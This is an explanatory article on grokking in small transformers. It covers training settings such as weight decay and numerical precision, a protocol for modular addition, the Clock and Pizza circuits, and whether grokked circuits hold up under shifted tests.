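# Grokking in small transformers and whether the circuits it produces generalise out of distribution

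## What grokking is and what counts as a shifted test

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples, keeps failing on new examples of the same task for a long time, and then begins to answer them correctly without any change to the data or settings. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022, in very small networks that filled in tables of modular arithmetic. Much work has followed, partly because networks this small are easier to analyse. Researchers can look for the mechanism behind the late success and then test what else it can do.

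### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples with known answers, measures its errors as a single number (the loss), and changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. Each round of changes is a step, and each pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Researchers keep some examples out of training as a test set, which many papers call the validation or held-out set. A network that scores well on the training set and badly on the test set has overfitted. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), engineers typically stop training around this point, when the loss on test data has begun to rise.

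Training accuracy measures only whether the right answer gets the highest score. The loss also depends on how far ahead of the others that score is, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, so the network's weights can keep changing long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

Many of these experiments also use weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write it as an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

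total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets how much that size counts. The optimiser AdamW has a similar effect because it multiplies every weight by a number just below one at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, both usual in grokking experiments, that number is 0.999 in the standard implementation. A weight that no longer helps with the training examples loses half its size in about 700 steps. This favours solutions that need only small weights.

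### A transformer as a grid

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are usually whole symbols such as a number or a name. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the hidden state at that position, and passes the hidden states through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each hidden state, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. The last layer's output at the last position gives a score for every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the answer.

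A transformer's hidden states can be laid out in a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Information moves up through the layers and right to later tokens. An ordinary transformer applies the same weights at every position within a layer, but different layers have different weights, so a calculation in layer 2 can't use something stored in the weights of layer 7. This matters a great deal when a network has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another, but hardly at all for modular arithmetic.

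### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation on two symbols. Their best-known case is division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 gives 1. On a 97-hour clock, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one full turn plus 1. The full table, excluding division by zero, has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained on a random half of these and tested on the other half.

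The network received each of the 97 numbers as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so it had to infer any structure it used from how the symbols behave in equations. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku. The transformer had two layers, hidden states of 128 numbers, and about 400,000 weights outside the embedding tables.

Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to reach the same level. Test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before falling, and such a rise is the standard sign that a network has overfitted and training should stop. Power and colleagues ran this case without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used a weight decay of 1 and ran for at most 100,000 steps.

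The discovery was partly luck. According to Quanta Magazine, Power told a conference in 2022 that a team member had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop a training run. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's science fiction, where to grok something is to understand it so completely that one becomes part of it, which overstates the understanding involved in filling in a table.

The delay before generalisation grows as the training set shrinks. Power and colleagues measured this on the composition table of S5, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. When they trained on about 25–30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, which compounds to five to eight times as long over five points. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With plenty of training data, the network generalised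 at about the same time as it fitted the training set, so the long delay occurs only when the data are barely sufficient.

Long training does not always lead to generalisation. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training set but never generalised within the allowed steps, even when that set contained 95% of the table. In another experiment, Power and colleagues gave up to 3,000 training equations wrong answers, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy. Networks of this size can evidently store thousands of arbitrary answers, so a perfect training score is no evidence that they have found a rule.

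Other groups have reproduced the basic effect many times. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, and test accuracy approached 100% after around 10,000 epochs. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, measured the delay as the number of steps between training accuracy first reaching 99% and test accuracy first reaching 99%. Five runs of their one-layer transformer, trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, gave delays from 30,000 to 76,000 steps. The runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, so a single grokking curve is weak evidence of how long another run will take.

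The delay defines grokking. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this explicitly and warns against using the word for every late improvement in a test curve.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

A circuit is the part of a network, traced through its layers and token positions, that carries out a given computation. Two kinds of circuit can score perfectly on the same training set. A memorising circuit stores each training answer separately, like a lookup table. If it were trained on half of the division problems modulo 97, it would store 4,656 unrelated answers, which would not help with the other 4,656 problems. A generalising circuit computes answers by a rule, so it also works on unseen problems. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks use such a rule, treating addition as rotation around a circle.

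A network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit at the same time. Varma and colleagues explain the delay in grokking by proposing that the generalising circuit is slower to learn but needs smaller weights, so it eventually displaces the memorising one. Training and test accuracy curves alone do not show which circuit a network is using. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose curves match those of grokking, although it does not compute its answers the way a generalising circuit would.

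### What a random test can show

Power and colleagues drew their test set at random from the same table as the training set, and nearly everyone who works on modular arithmetic does the same. A lookup table of the training examples fails this kind of test, so a network that passes has learned something better.

It is also an easy test. In addition modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 pairs in training, each number is the first operand in 97 pairs, about 48 of which are in the training set. The same is true for the second operand. Even with only a fifth of the pairs in training, the chance that any number is missing from either position is below one in ten million. Every test question therefore combines two numbers that the network has seen many times in the same positions. Addition makes the test easier still because a + b equals b + a, so about half of the test pairs in an even split also appear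 in the training set in reverse order.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) shows how easy a random test can be. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution and describes test data that differ in kind from the training data.) Shintani wrote a simple baseline for adding two-digit numbers that only collects single-column rules from the training sums. Each rule gives the resulting digit and carry for a pair of digits, with or without a carry coming in. The baseline scored 100% on a random fifth of the sums, because the other four fifths supplied every rule it needed. On the same task, it scored zero when Shintani instead held out sums by their pairs of final digits, so that the test pairs never occurred in training. It also scored zero on a split that held out sustained carrying.

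Shintani found a similar result after training a very small transformer on all 10,000 two-digit sums. The network answered 92% of them correctly in the format used in training, but only 0.08% when each number had an extra leading zero, so that 49+07 became 049+007. The network had not grokked, since it was trained without weight decay and had no held-out sums on which to generalise late, so the result is not evidence against grokked circuits in particular. It does show that accuracy above 90% can depend on a formatting detail that a person would barely notice.

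### Four ways to shift a test

A shifted test changes something systematic between training and testing. The result means little unless training gave the network the information it needs to answer. Adding a 98th symbol to the modular table would be a pointless shift, because the symbols are arbitrary and the network could not learn from training what the new one stands for. Tables of abstract symbols leave limited room for fair shifts. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides one by splitting the 9,409 pairs at random as usual but writing each sum as text, which makes it possible to put filler before the sum and move it to another place in the input. Most of the important shifts discussed below need a richer task.

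One way to build a shifted test is to combine facts that the network has seen only on their own. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) train transformers on single facts and on two-hop facts, which chain two single ones (Barack's wife is Michelle, Michelle was born in 1964, so Barack's wife was born in 1964). They leave some of the single facts out of every chain in the training set. The random test uses new chains of facts that appear in other training chains, while the shifted test uses chains of the facts that were left out. The network has trained on each of these facts individually, so a failure on the shifted test can't be explained by facts missing from the training set.

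A test can also use longer chains than those in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) calls this depth extrapolation and separates it from the previous shift. For instance, a network might train on chains of up to five facts and then be tested on chains of ten. The facts and the links between them are familiar, but the network has to apply the rule more times than it did for any training chain.

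A third possibility is to add facts after the network has grokked. He et al. train a grokked network on 2,000 new single facts, then test it on two-hop questions that involve them. People do this without effort. Someone who knows how to work out when a friend's wife was born does not need to relearn the method after making a new friend.

The last shift tests which rule a network has learned when two rules fit the training set equally well. Only cases where the rules give different answers can show this. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) uses the task of turning English statements into questions. The wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In the training sentences these are the same word. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" they differ, and the wrong rule produces "Doesn't my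 unicorn who sing does move?" A network that follows the wrong rule scores 100% on the ordinary test and 0% on sentences like this one. In the paper's experiments, every network reached 100% on the ordinary test, but scores on the shifted test varied widely with the training data.

The timing of a shifted test also matters. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that, on the same question task, scores on the disagreeing cases kept rising long after the ordinary test score had levelled off. They call this structural grokking. The name can be confusing, because the late improvement in the original effect is on test examples from the same pool as the training data, while here it is on examples from outside that pool. A network can improve late on both kinds of test, or improve late on the first and never on the second.

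These shifts test a circuit in different ways. Using new facts, or facts the network has not seen in chains, keeps the rule the same but changes where the network must find the facts. Longer chains use the same facts but require the network to apply the rule more times. Cases where the intended rule and an alternative give different answers show whether the network has learned the intended rule at all. A circuit could easily handle one of these shifts and fail another, so it is more useful to ask which shifts a grokked circuit can handle, and what in its structure determines this, than to ask whether grokking generalises.

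## Training a small transformer until it groks

A few training settings determine whether a network generalises after fitting its data, and how long it takes. Training on addition tables is a good way to learn what these settings do, because a run takes minutes and many groups have published step counts.

### Share of the table

The delay grows as the training share shrinks, so Manir and Rupa used only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, while *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) kept the original half. Extra examples seem to shorten the delay only if they add something new. When *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) padded the training set for addition modulo 31 with duplicates or renamed versions of the same sums, the delay stayed close to its usual value for that table.

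### Weight decay

Weight decay has the largest effect of any setting in these experiments. The table shows two sweeps that used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and three seeds per value. The middle column gives the number of steps between fitting the training set and generalising. The right-hand column gives the step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90% in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), which trained transformers on addition and multiplication together.

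| Weight decay | Manir and Rupa, 20% of the table | *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, 50% of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tried | never |
| 0.01 | never in 400,000 steps | not tried |
| 0.1 | 203,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.2 | not tried | 45,000 |
| 0.3 | not tried | 28,000 |
| 0.5 | 35,000 | 16,000 |
| 1.0 | 44,000 | 13,000 |
| 2.0 | 65,000 | not tried |
| 5.0 | 24,000 | not tried |

For weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of steps in the right-hand column is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, and the product of the two stays between about 8,100 and 9,800. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* found the same relation in one-layer transformers with 12 seeds per setting, where the delay varied as weight decay to the power −1.02. Above 0.5, increasing weight decay stops helping. Manir and Rupa call 5.0 the best value for transformers, but in their five-seed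 runs the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both 1.0 and 5.0.

They also describe a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay, outside which grokking fails. This range applies to their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers without attention. The MLPs grokked after about 25,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.001, but could not fit the training set with 0.002. The transformers needed a minimum weight decay to grok, but had no upper limit within the range tested.

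### Size of the initial weights

The idea that weight size controls grokking goes back to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which attributed the delay in generalisation to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data long before the weights shrink to a size at which it generalises.

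Manir and Rupa found some support for this. They trained five networks of the same width, with one run per configuration. The networks' typical weights started between 0.12 and 0.21, and all five grokked when these had fallen to between 0.016 and 0.025, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) varied the starting size directly in an MLP trained to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. When they multiplied the default initial weights by 4 instead of 8, grokking began after about 50,000 steps instead of 100,000.

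Grokking does not require shrinking weights, however. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) produced it in networks whose weights grew throughout. The paper also found that scaling up a network's outputs could lengthen an existing delay before generalisation, but could not make a network grok if it otherwise never generalised.

### Depth, width and other design choices

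Manir and Rupa report that depth has an irregular effect on grokking, though they varied it only in MLPs. Four of five two-layer networks grokked, none of the four-layer ones did, and three of five eight-layer ones did with the help of shortcut connections and normalisation. The four-layer networks never fitted their training data, and depth was probably not the cause. With lighter weight decay, twice the width and a higher learning rate, four-layer MLPs grokked on all five seeds.

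Smaller design choices can matter as much. In the four-layer MLPs that grokked, switching the activation function from ReLU to the smoother GELU cut the mean delay from 197,000 steps to 46,000. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) varied the position of layer normalisation, which rescales a hidden state to a standard size, in a one-layer transformer. The transformer generalised soonest when they normalised only the input to the feed-forward network. It did not generalise within 10,000 epochs when they normalised only the inputs that determine the attention weights.

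### Optimiser and learning rate

The effect of a weight-decay value depends on the optimiser and learning rate. AdamW shrinks weights in proportion to weight decay times learning rate, so raising either one shrinks them faster. Singh and colleagues found that raising either one also made the model generalise earlier.

Manir and Rupa report that transformers need 5,000 times as much weight decay as MLPs, but most of that gap comes from differences in optimizer and learning rate. Their transformers used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, so a weight decay of 5.0 removes 0.5% of each weight per step. The MLPs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the long-run effect of each update by ten because most of it carries over into the next. The MLPs' best weight decay, 0.001, therefore removes about 0.03% per step. Measured by how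 much each weight shrinks per step, the gap is about 17-fold, or threefold if the transformers do equally well with a weight decay of 1.0.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives a timescale from these settings for a simplified model:

timescale ∝ (1 − β) / (η × λ)

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and β the momentum. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the largest test of the trade-off between η and λ. It trained 1,890 transformers on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. In the middle of the weight-decay range, the lowest learning rate that produced grokking was inversely proportional to weight decay. Each combination had only one seed, but the boundary between runs that grokked and runs that didn't is based on dozens of combinations.

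### Numerical precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and grokking experiments run long enough for this to matter. The usual loss is based on the softmax, which turns the scores z for the possible answers into probabilities. For a correct answer y, the loss is

loss = −log( e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_k) )

In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once the right answer's score leads every other score by about 16, the sum in the softmax denominator rounds to its largest term and the loss is exactly zero. The gradient on the right answer's score is then also zero for that example. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The lead required is about 7 in 16-bit numbers and 36 in 64-bit numbers.

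Networks reach such leads in score because, once they have fitted the training set, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss without changing any answer. Weight decay limits this growth. When Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs without weight decay on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, it rose until softmax collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit.

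Two changes to training confirmed the cause. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, a method called StableMax, produced grokking without weight decay. Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights eliminated the delay, and a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. StableMax is more useful for diagnosis than as a general replacement for softmax, since it lowered accuracy on the ImageNet image benchmark from 69.3% to 65.9%.

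### Grokking as a rate over many seeds

Many of the results above rest on three to five runs per setting. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used a transformer small enough to train hundreds of times. It has 11,856 weights, two layers and hidden states of 16 numbers. Its developers had pretrained it on a small amount of web text, and Ootani trained it further on sums written as text, such as 7+5= with the answer 2 (modulo 10). Ootani counted a run as grokked if its accuracy on held-out sums reached 70% at any point in 1,200 to 1,500 epochs.

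With 80% of the table used for training, the share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Ootani reports ten seeds per value, but 27% must come from more than ten runs. Raising the accuracy threshold for grokking from 70% to 80% changes the shares to 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%, so the rise and fall do not depend on the exact threshold.

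These rates measure whether a network generalised before the deadline more than whether it did so after a long delay, because Ootani's curves at a weight decay of 0.1 show training accuracy leading held-out accuracy only briefly, and by a few tenths at most. Each run also lasted at most 7,500 steps (80 sums in batches of 16 make five steps per epoch), while a weight decay of 0.01 at Ootani's learning rate of 0.003 takes about 23,000 steps to halve an unused weight. Some of the runs that failed at 0.01 might therefore have succeeded with more time.

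The share of possible inputs used for training mattered just as much. On (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, none of ten runs grokked with about 8% of the inputs in training, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. With 20% in training, lowering the modulus to 8 raised the number that grokked from four to ten, but changing the formula to (a+b)·(c+d) changed it by at most one. Ootani concludes that the number of possible answers matters more than the form of the calculation. A smaller modulus did not always help, however. On a three-input task with 30% of the inputs in training, every seed failed with modulus 5 and every seed succeeded with modulus 6.

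Splitting the task between two networks made better use of scarce data. Ootani gave one network 160 examples of the full calculation, and gave a pair of networks 80 multiplications and 80 additions. At a weight decay of 0.1, the single network never grokked, while the pair passed the threshold on all ten seeds. A single network that also learned to write out the intermediate results still failed every time. The 160 full examples covered only 1.6% of the full task, while each set of 80 covered 80% of its multiplication or addition table, which is probably why the pair succeeded. Much of that success was memorisation, since many of the pairs did far worse on intermediate sums that the adding network had not seen.

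Ootani also searched the network's number embeddings for the circular arrangement that Nanda and colleagues described, but did not find it. The outputs of successful runs were periodic, but correct answers to a periodic problem largely have to be periodic.

### Three misleading stories

The study's test of rounding is its most useful part for anyone planning an experiment. Changing the number of processor threads changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, and so the last digits of the result. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, keeping the data split, batch order and initial weights the same for each pair. In 49 pairs, one run succeeded and the other failed. One seed went from 80% accuracy to zero, and another from 25% to 100%. The total number of successes changed little, with 74 on one thread and 81 on four. When 100 seeds were compared on a CPU and a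 GPU, the outcome differed for 19 of them, with 86 successes on the CPU and 85 on the GPU.

Before running these controls, Ootani had three striking results from single runs: a calculation that seemed beyond the network's ability, a change in thread count that seemed to cut success from 95% to 55%, and a GPU that seemed to give 45% success where a CPU gave 95%. The thread and GPU effects disappeared once there were enough paired seeds. Ootani treats the apparent limit on ability as a seed effect too, but this is hard to reconcile with the network failing on all ten seeds at 8% coverage and succeeding with more training data. Repeating a run guards against luck, but not against a bad setting that every run shares, such as too little training data.

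### The same tests in larger networks

Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, repeated parts of this work with networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights. All were trained from scratch for up to 15,000 epochs, with 12 seeds per setting and success criteria fixed in advance. To count as a success, a run now had to reach 70% on two consecutive checks. On a plain version of the addition task, under the same settings, the median time to grok rose from 700 epochs for the smallest network to 900 for the middle one and 2,300 for the largest.

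One experiment removed every sum with certain first numbers from training. For a stated class of possible rules, Ootani calculated the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve on the test sums. This ceiling was 100% with no numbers removed, 71% with one, 43% with two and 14% with three. None of 144 runs exceeded its ceiling by more than chance allows, whatever the size of the network, so a larger network does not help when the training data do not determine the test answers.

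In another experiment, the same digit had different meanings as the first and second number in a sum. At a moderate level of mismatch, 7 of 12 of the smallest networks grokked, 2 of 12 of the middle ones and none of the largest. Lower learning rates and a tripled training budget got at most one of the 12 largest networks to grok.

The weight-decay results were less decisive. At a weight decay of 0.01, the number of successes out of 12 fell from 10 to 8 to 1 as the networks grew, while at 0.1 and 0.3 every network succeeded. Ootani concludes that the first study's setup, which used a pretrained network, caused the fall at high weight decay. But that fall occurred at 1.0, and the new experiments stopped at 0.3, so they do not test this conclusion.

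### How failure shows in the curves

When a network fails to grok, the training curve is the first thing to check. If training accuracy never reaches 100%, weight decay is probably too strong, as in Manir and Rupa's MLPs. If training accuracy is perfect but test accuracy stays near chance, the usual causes are too little data, too little weight decay or too few steps, and only a longer run can show whether the problem is too few steps. Softmax collapse can produce the same accuracy plot, or a test curve that starts to climb and then freezes. Its sign is a training loss of exactly zero on many examples. Prieto and colleagues also saw learning stop early when AdamW's ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, was too large for the tiny updates late in training.

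Sometimes training and test accuracy rise together, without the delay that defines grokking. This can happen because a large share of the data is used for training, or because of how the inputs are encoded. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay in modular addition by giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input, which made the training set harder to memorise.

A network can later lose the test accuracy it gained by grokking. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) first reported this, and Prakash and Martin extended the work, calling the effect anti-grokking. Their digit-recognition network, trained without weight decay, reached its best test accuracy after about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The average test accuracy of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 fell from 97% to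 68%. Both networks stayed well above chance, which is 10% for the digits and below 1% for the addition, although the abstract describes a return to chance. In the digit network, a weight decay of 0.01 reduced the collapse to a slight dip. Prakash and Martin do not give the weight decay for the addition run, so it is unclear whether the usual settings would prevent the loss there.

They can detect the change without test data by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and checking whether any structure survives. Structure survives when a few weights have become very large. In both tasks, it appeared only after the collapse. It also appeared in the digit network with weight decay, whose accuracy barely fell, so it is a warning sign but doesn't measure the damage.

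*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes a different collapse, in which training and test accuracy fall together under a newer optimiser called Muon. The damage was in the final layer, which turns hidden states into answers. New final layers, fitted only to the training examples, recovered 98–100% accuracy on held-out sums at selected failed checkpoints, so a fall in test accuracy does not prove that the network has lost its generalising circuit. A numerically corrected loss prevented the collapse on all five seeds up to step 100,000, while cutting the learning rate tenfold after grokking did not prevent it on any.

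### A protocol for modular addition

The following settings should produce a clear delay before generalisation with little compute. They are close to those used by Nanda and colleagues, whose networks are the best understood.

1. Use addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs. Put a random 30% (3,830 pairs) in the training set and keep the other 8,939 for testing. Draw a new split for each seed, and save it.
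2. Train a one-layer transformer with hidden states of 128 numbers, four attention heads, a feed-forward layer of 512 units and no layer normalisation. Use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, and process the whole training set at every step. Store the weights as 32-bit numbers but calculate the softmax and loss in 64-bit.
3. Run ten seeds, as *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) does for each setting. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so a comparison of similar settings needs far more. Use the same seeds in both arms, and keep the device and thread count fixed.
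4. Check test accuracy every 100 steps. Count a run as grokked when it reaches 98% on three consecutive checks, the rule in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*. Do not use the best score of the whole run. Ootani found that this produced four false violations of the accuracy ceiling, because the highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one.
5. Continue every run to 50,000 steps, even after it groks, so that a late collapse has a chance to show. Save the weights when the network first fits the training set, several times during the delay, at grokking and at the end.
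6. Record accuracy and loss on both sets, the overall size of the weights, the share of training examples with a loss of exactly zero, and the steps at which training and test accuracy first reach 99%.
7. Add two control arms with the same seeds. One has no weight decay and should fit the training set without generalising by the deadline. The other trains on 80% of the table and should show little or no delay.
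8. Report runs that miss the deadline as "longer than 50,000 steps" and give the median delay. An average over successful runs alone makes an unreliable setting look fast. In Manir and Rupa, the eight-layer MLPs have a shorter mean delay than the two-layer ones, 33,000 steps against 72,000, but two of the five eight-layer runs never grokked and so do not count towards it.

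## Reading a grokked circuit and explaining why it forms late

The protocol above produces a network very similar to the one Nanda and colleagues analysed to learn how it adds. They worked out its calculation in enough detail to write it as a formula, then measured how much of that calculation was present at earlier points in training.

### The circuit for modular addition

The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock with p hours. The number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is the number of times the position goes around the circle as a increases from 0 to p. The embedding table, which turns each token into its first hidden state, stores the cosine and sine of this angle for a few frequencies.

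The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two numbers. With w = 2πk/p, they calculate

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of a + b on the same circle. The sum wraps around without any extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The last weights compare this position with that of every possible answer c:

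cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The output score for c is roughly a weighted sum of these cosines over the network's frequencies.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At k = 1, the number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. The angles add up to 463°, which is a full turn plus 103°, the position of 2. The network uses only the cosines (−0.22 and −0.90) and sines (−0.97 and −0.43), and the two identities combine them into a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, the coordinates of 103°. The table gives the final comparison for three equally weighted frequencies.

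| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Score | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score here, but only by 0.38. With p = 113, the lead from any one frequency is only 0.0015. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding a few together gives the right answer a clear lead. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

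### Evidence that the network adds this way

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how it computes them, so Nanda and colleagues also looked inside the network and edited it. The embedding table had substantial content at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those. Ten directions in the feed-forward layer's output, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost everything that reached the answer scores. Along each direction, a single term in a + b explained 93–98% of the variation.

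The edits are stronger evidence. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Deleting any one key frequency from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 feed-forward units with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of one frequency raised the loss by 3%. The full analysis covers one network, though the results for other depths, moduli and training shares were broadly similar.

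### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to measure the circuit in two ways before it had any visible effect. Restricted loss is computed with only the key frequencies kept in the output scores, so it falls as the generalising circuit improves. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers.

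The first phase, memorisation, lasted until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, and the model did not use the key frequencies. The second phase, circuit formation, lasted until epoch 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat. The third phase, cleanup, lasted until about epoch 14,000. Test loss dropped suddenly, and the total size of the weights fell sharply as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

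The generalising circuit therefore existed well before test accuracy jumped. Accuracy probably lagged because the memorising circuit was still adding wrong scores on unseen sums.

These measures can't forecast grokking in a new task because calculating them requires the frequencies of the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point about such measures in general and says that researchers have demonstrated them most completely in grokking.

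### Other circuits for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention and learned the circuit described above, which they call the Clock. The second had fixed attention weights, so its attention could not multiply information from the two numbers together, and it learned a different circuit, the Pizza.

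The Pizza circuit also starts with numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The direction of this midpoint from the centre identifies a + b. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are, which adds a factor to the score:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the extra factor lowers the right answer's score from 3 to 1.75 and raises the runner-up's from −0.5 to 0.22, so the answer is still correct. But when two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, and that frequency gives almost no information about the sum.

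Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it was zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because each circle worked at some values where the others failed. The ordinary network reached 100% with three circles. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one circuit to the other, and some networks learned arrangements that were not circles.

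A near-perfect score on a random test does not distinguish these circuits. It can also hide which inputs a circuit gets right by only a small margin, and the circuit is most likely to fail on those inputs if something else about the test changes.

### Grokked and directly trained networks

A network can learn the same features without delay. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 70% of the sums modulo 113 and varied the size of its initial weights. Large initial weights led to grokking and small ones to steady learning. In both cases, most hidden units responded to a single frequency. On a measure of this concentration, where a unit tuned to one frequency scores about 0.5, the networks that grokked averaged 0.43 and those that learned steadily averaged 0.53.

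The two groups differed in how many weights Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete before accuracy fell. Steadily trained networks became easier to compress as their initial weights got smaller, while grokked networks all compressed about equally well. The abstract reports steadily trained networks that were 25 times as compressible as the base model and five times as compressible as grokked networks. But these highly compressible networks had ten times the usual weight decay, and their frequency concentration had dropped nearly tenfold, so they hardly count as having the same features. The smaller advantage of the other steadily trained networks disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and was absent in the second task, classifying snapshots of a simulated magnet.

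In the magnet task, they also found no sign of progress before generalisation, so grokking may not always involve a long hidden phase of circuit formation. None of these networks was a transformer, but the results give no reason to think that a circuit that forms late is better than one learned directly.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues argue that the late switch happens because the generalising circuit has smaller weights and is therefore more efficient. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from a small weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. If two circuits both answer every training example correctly, moving weight from the less efficient to the more efficient one lowers the total loss. Training does this gradually, even after training accuracy is perfect.

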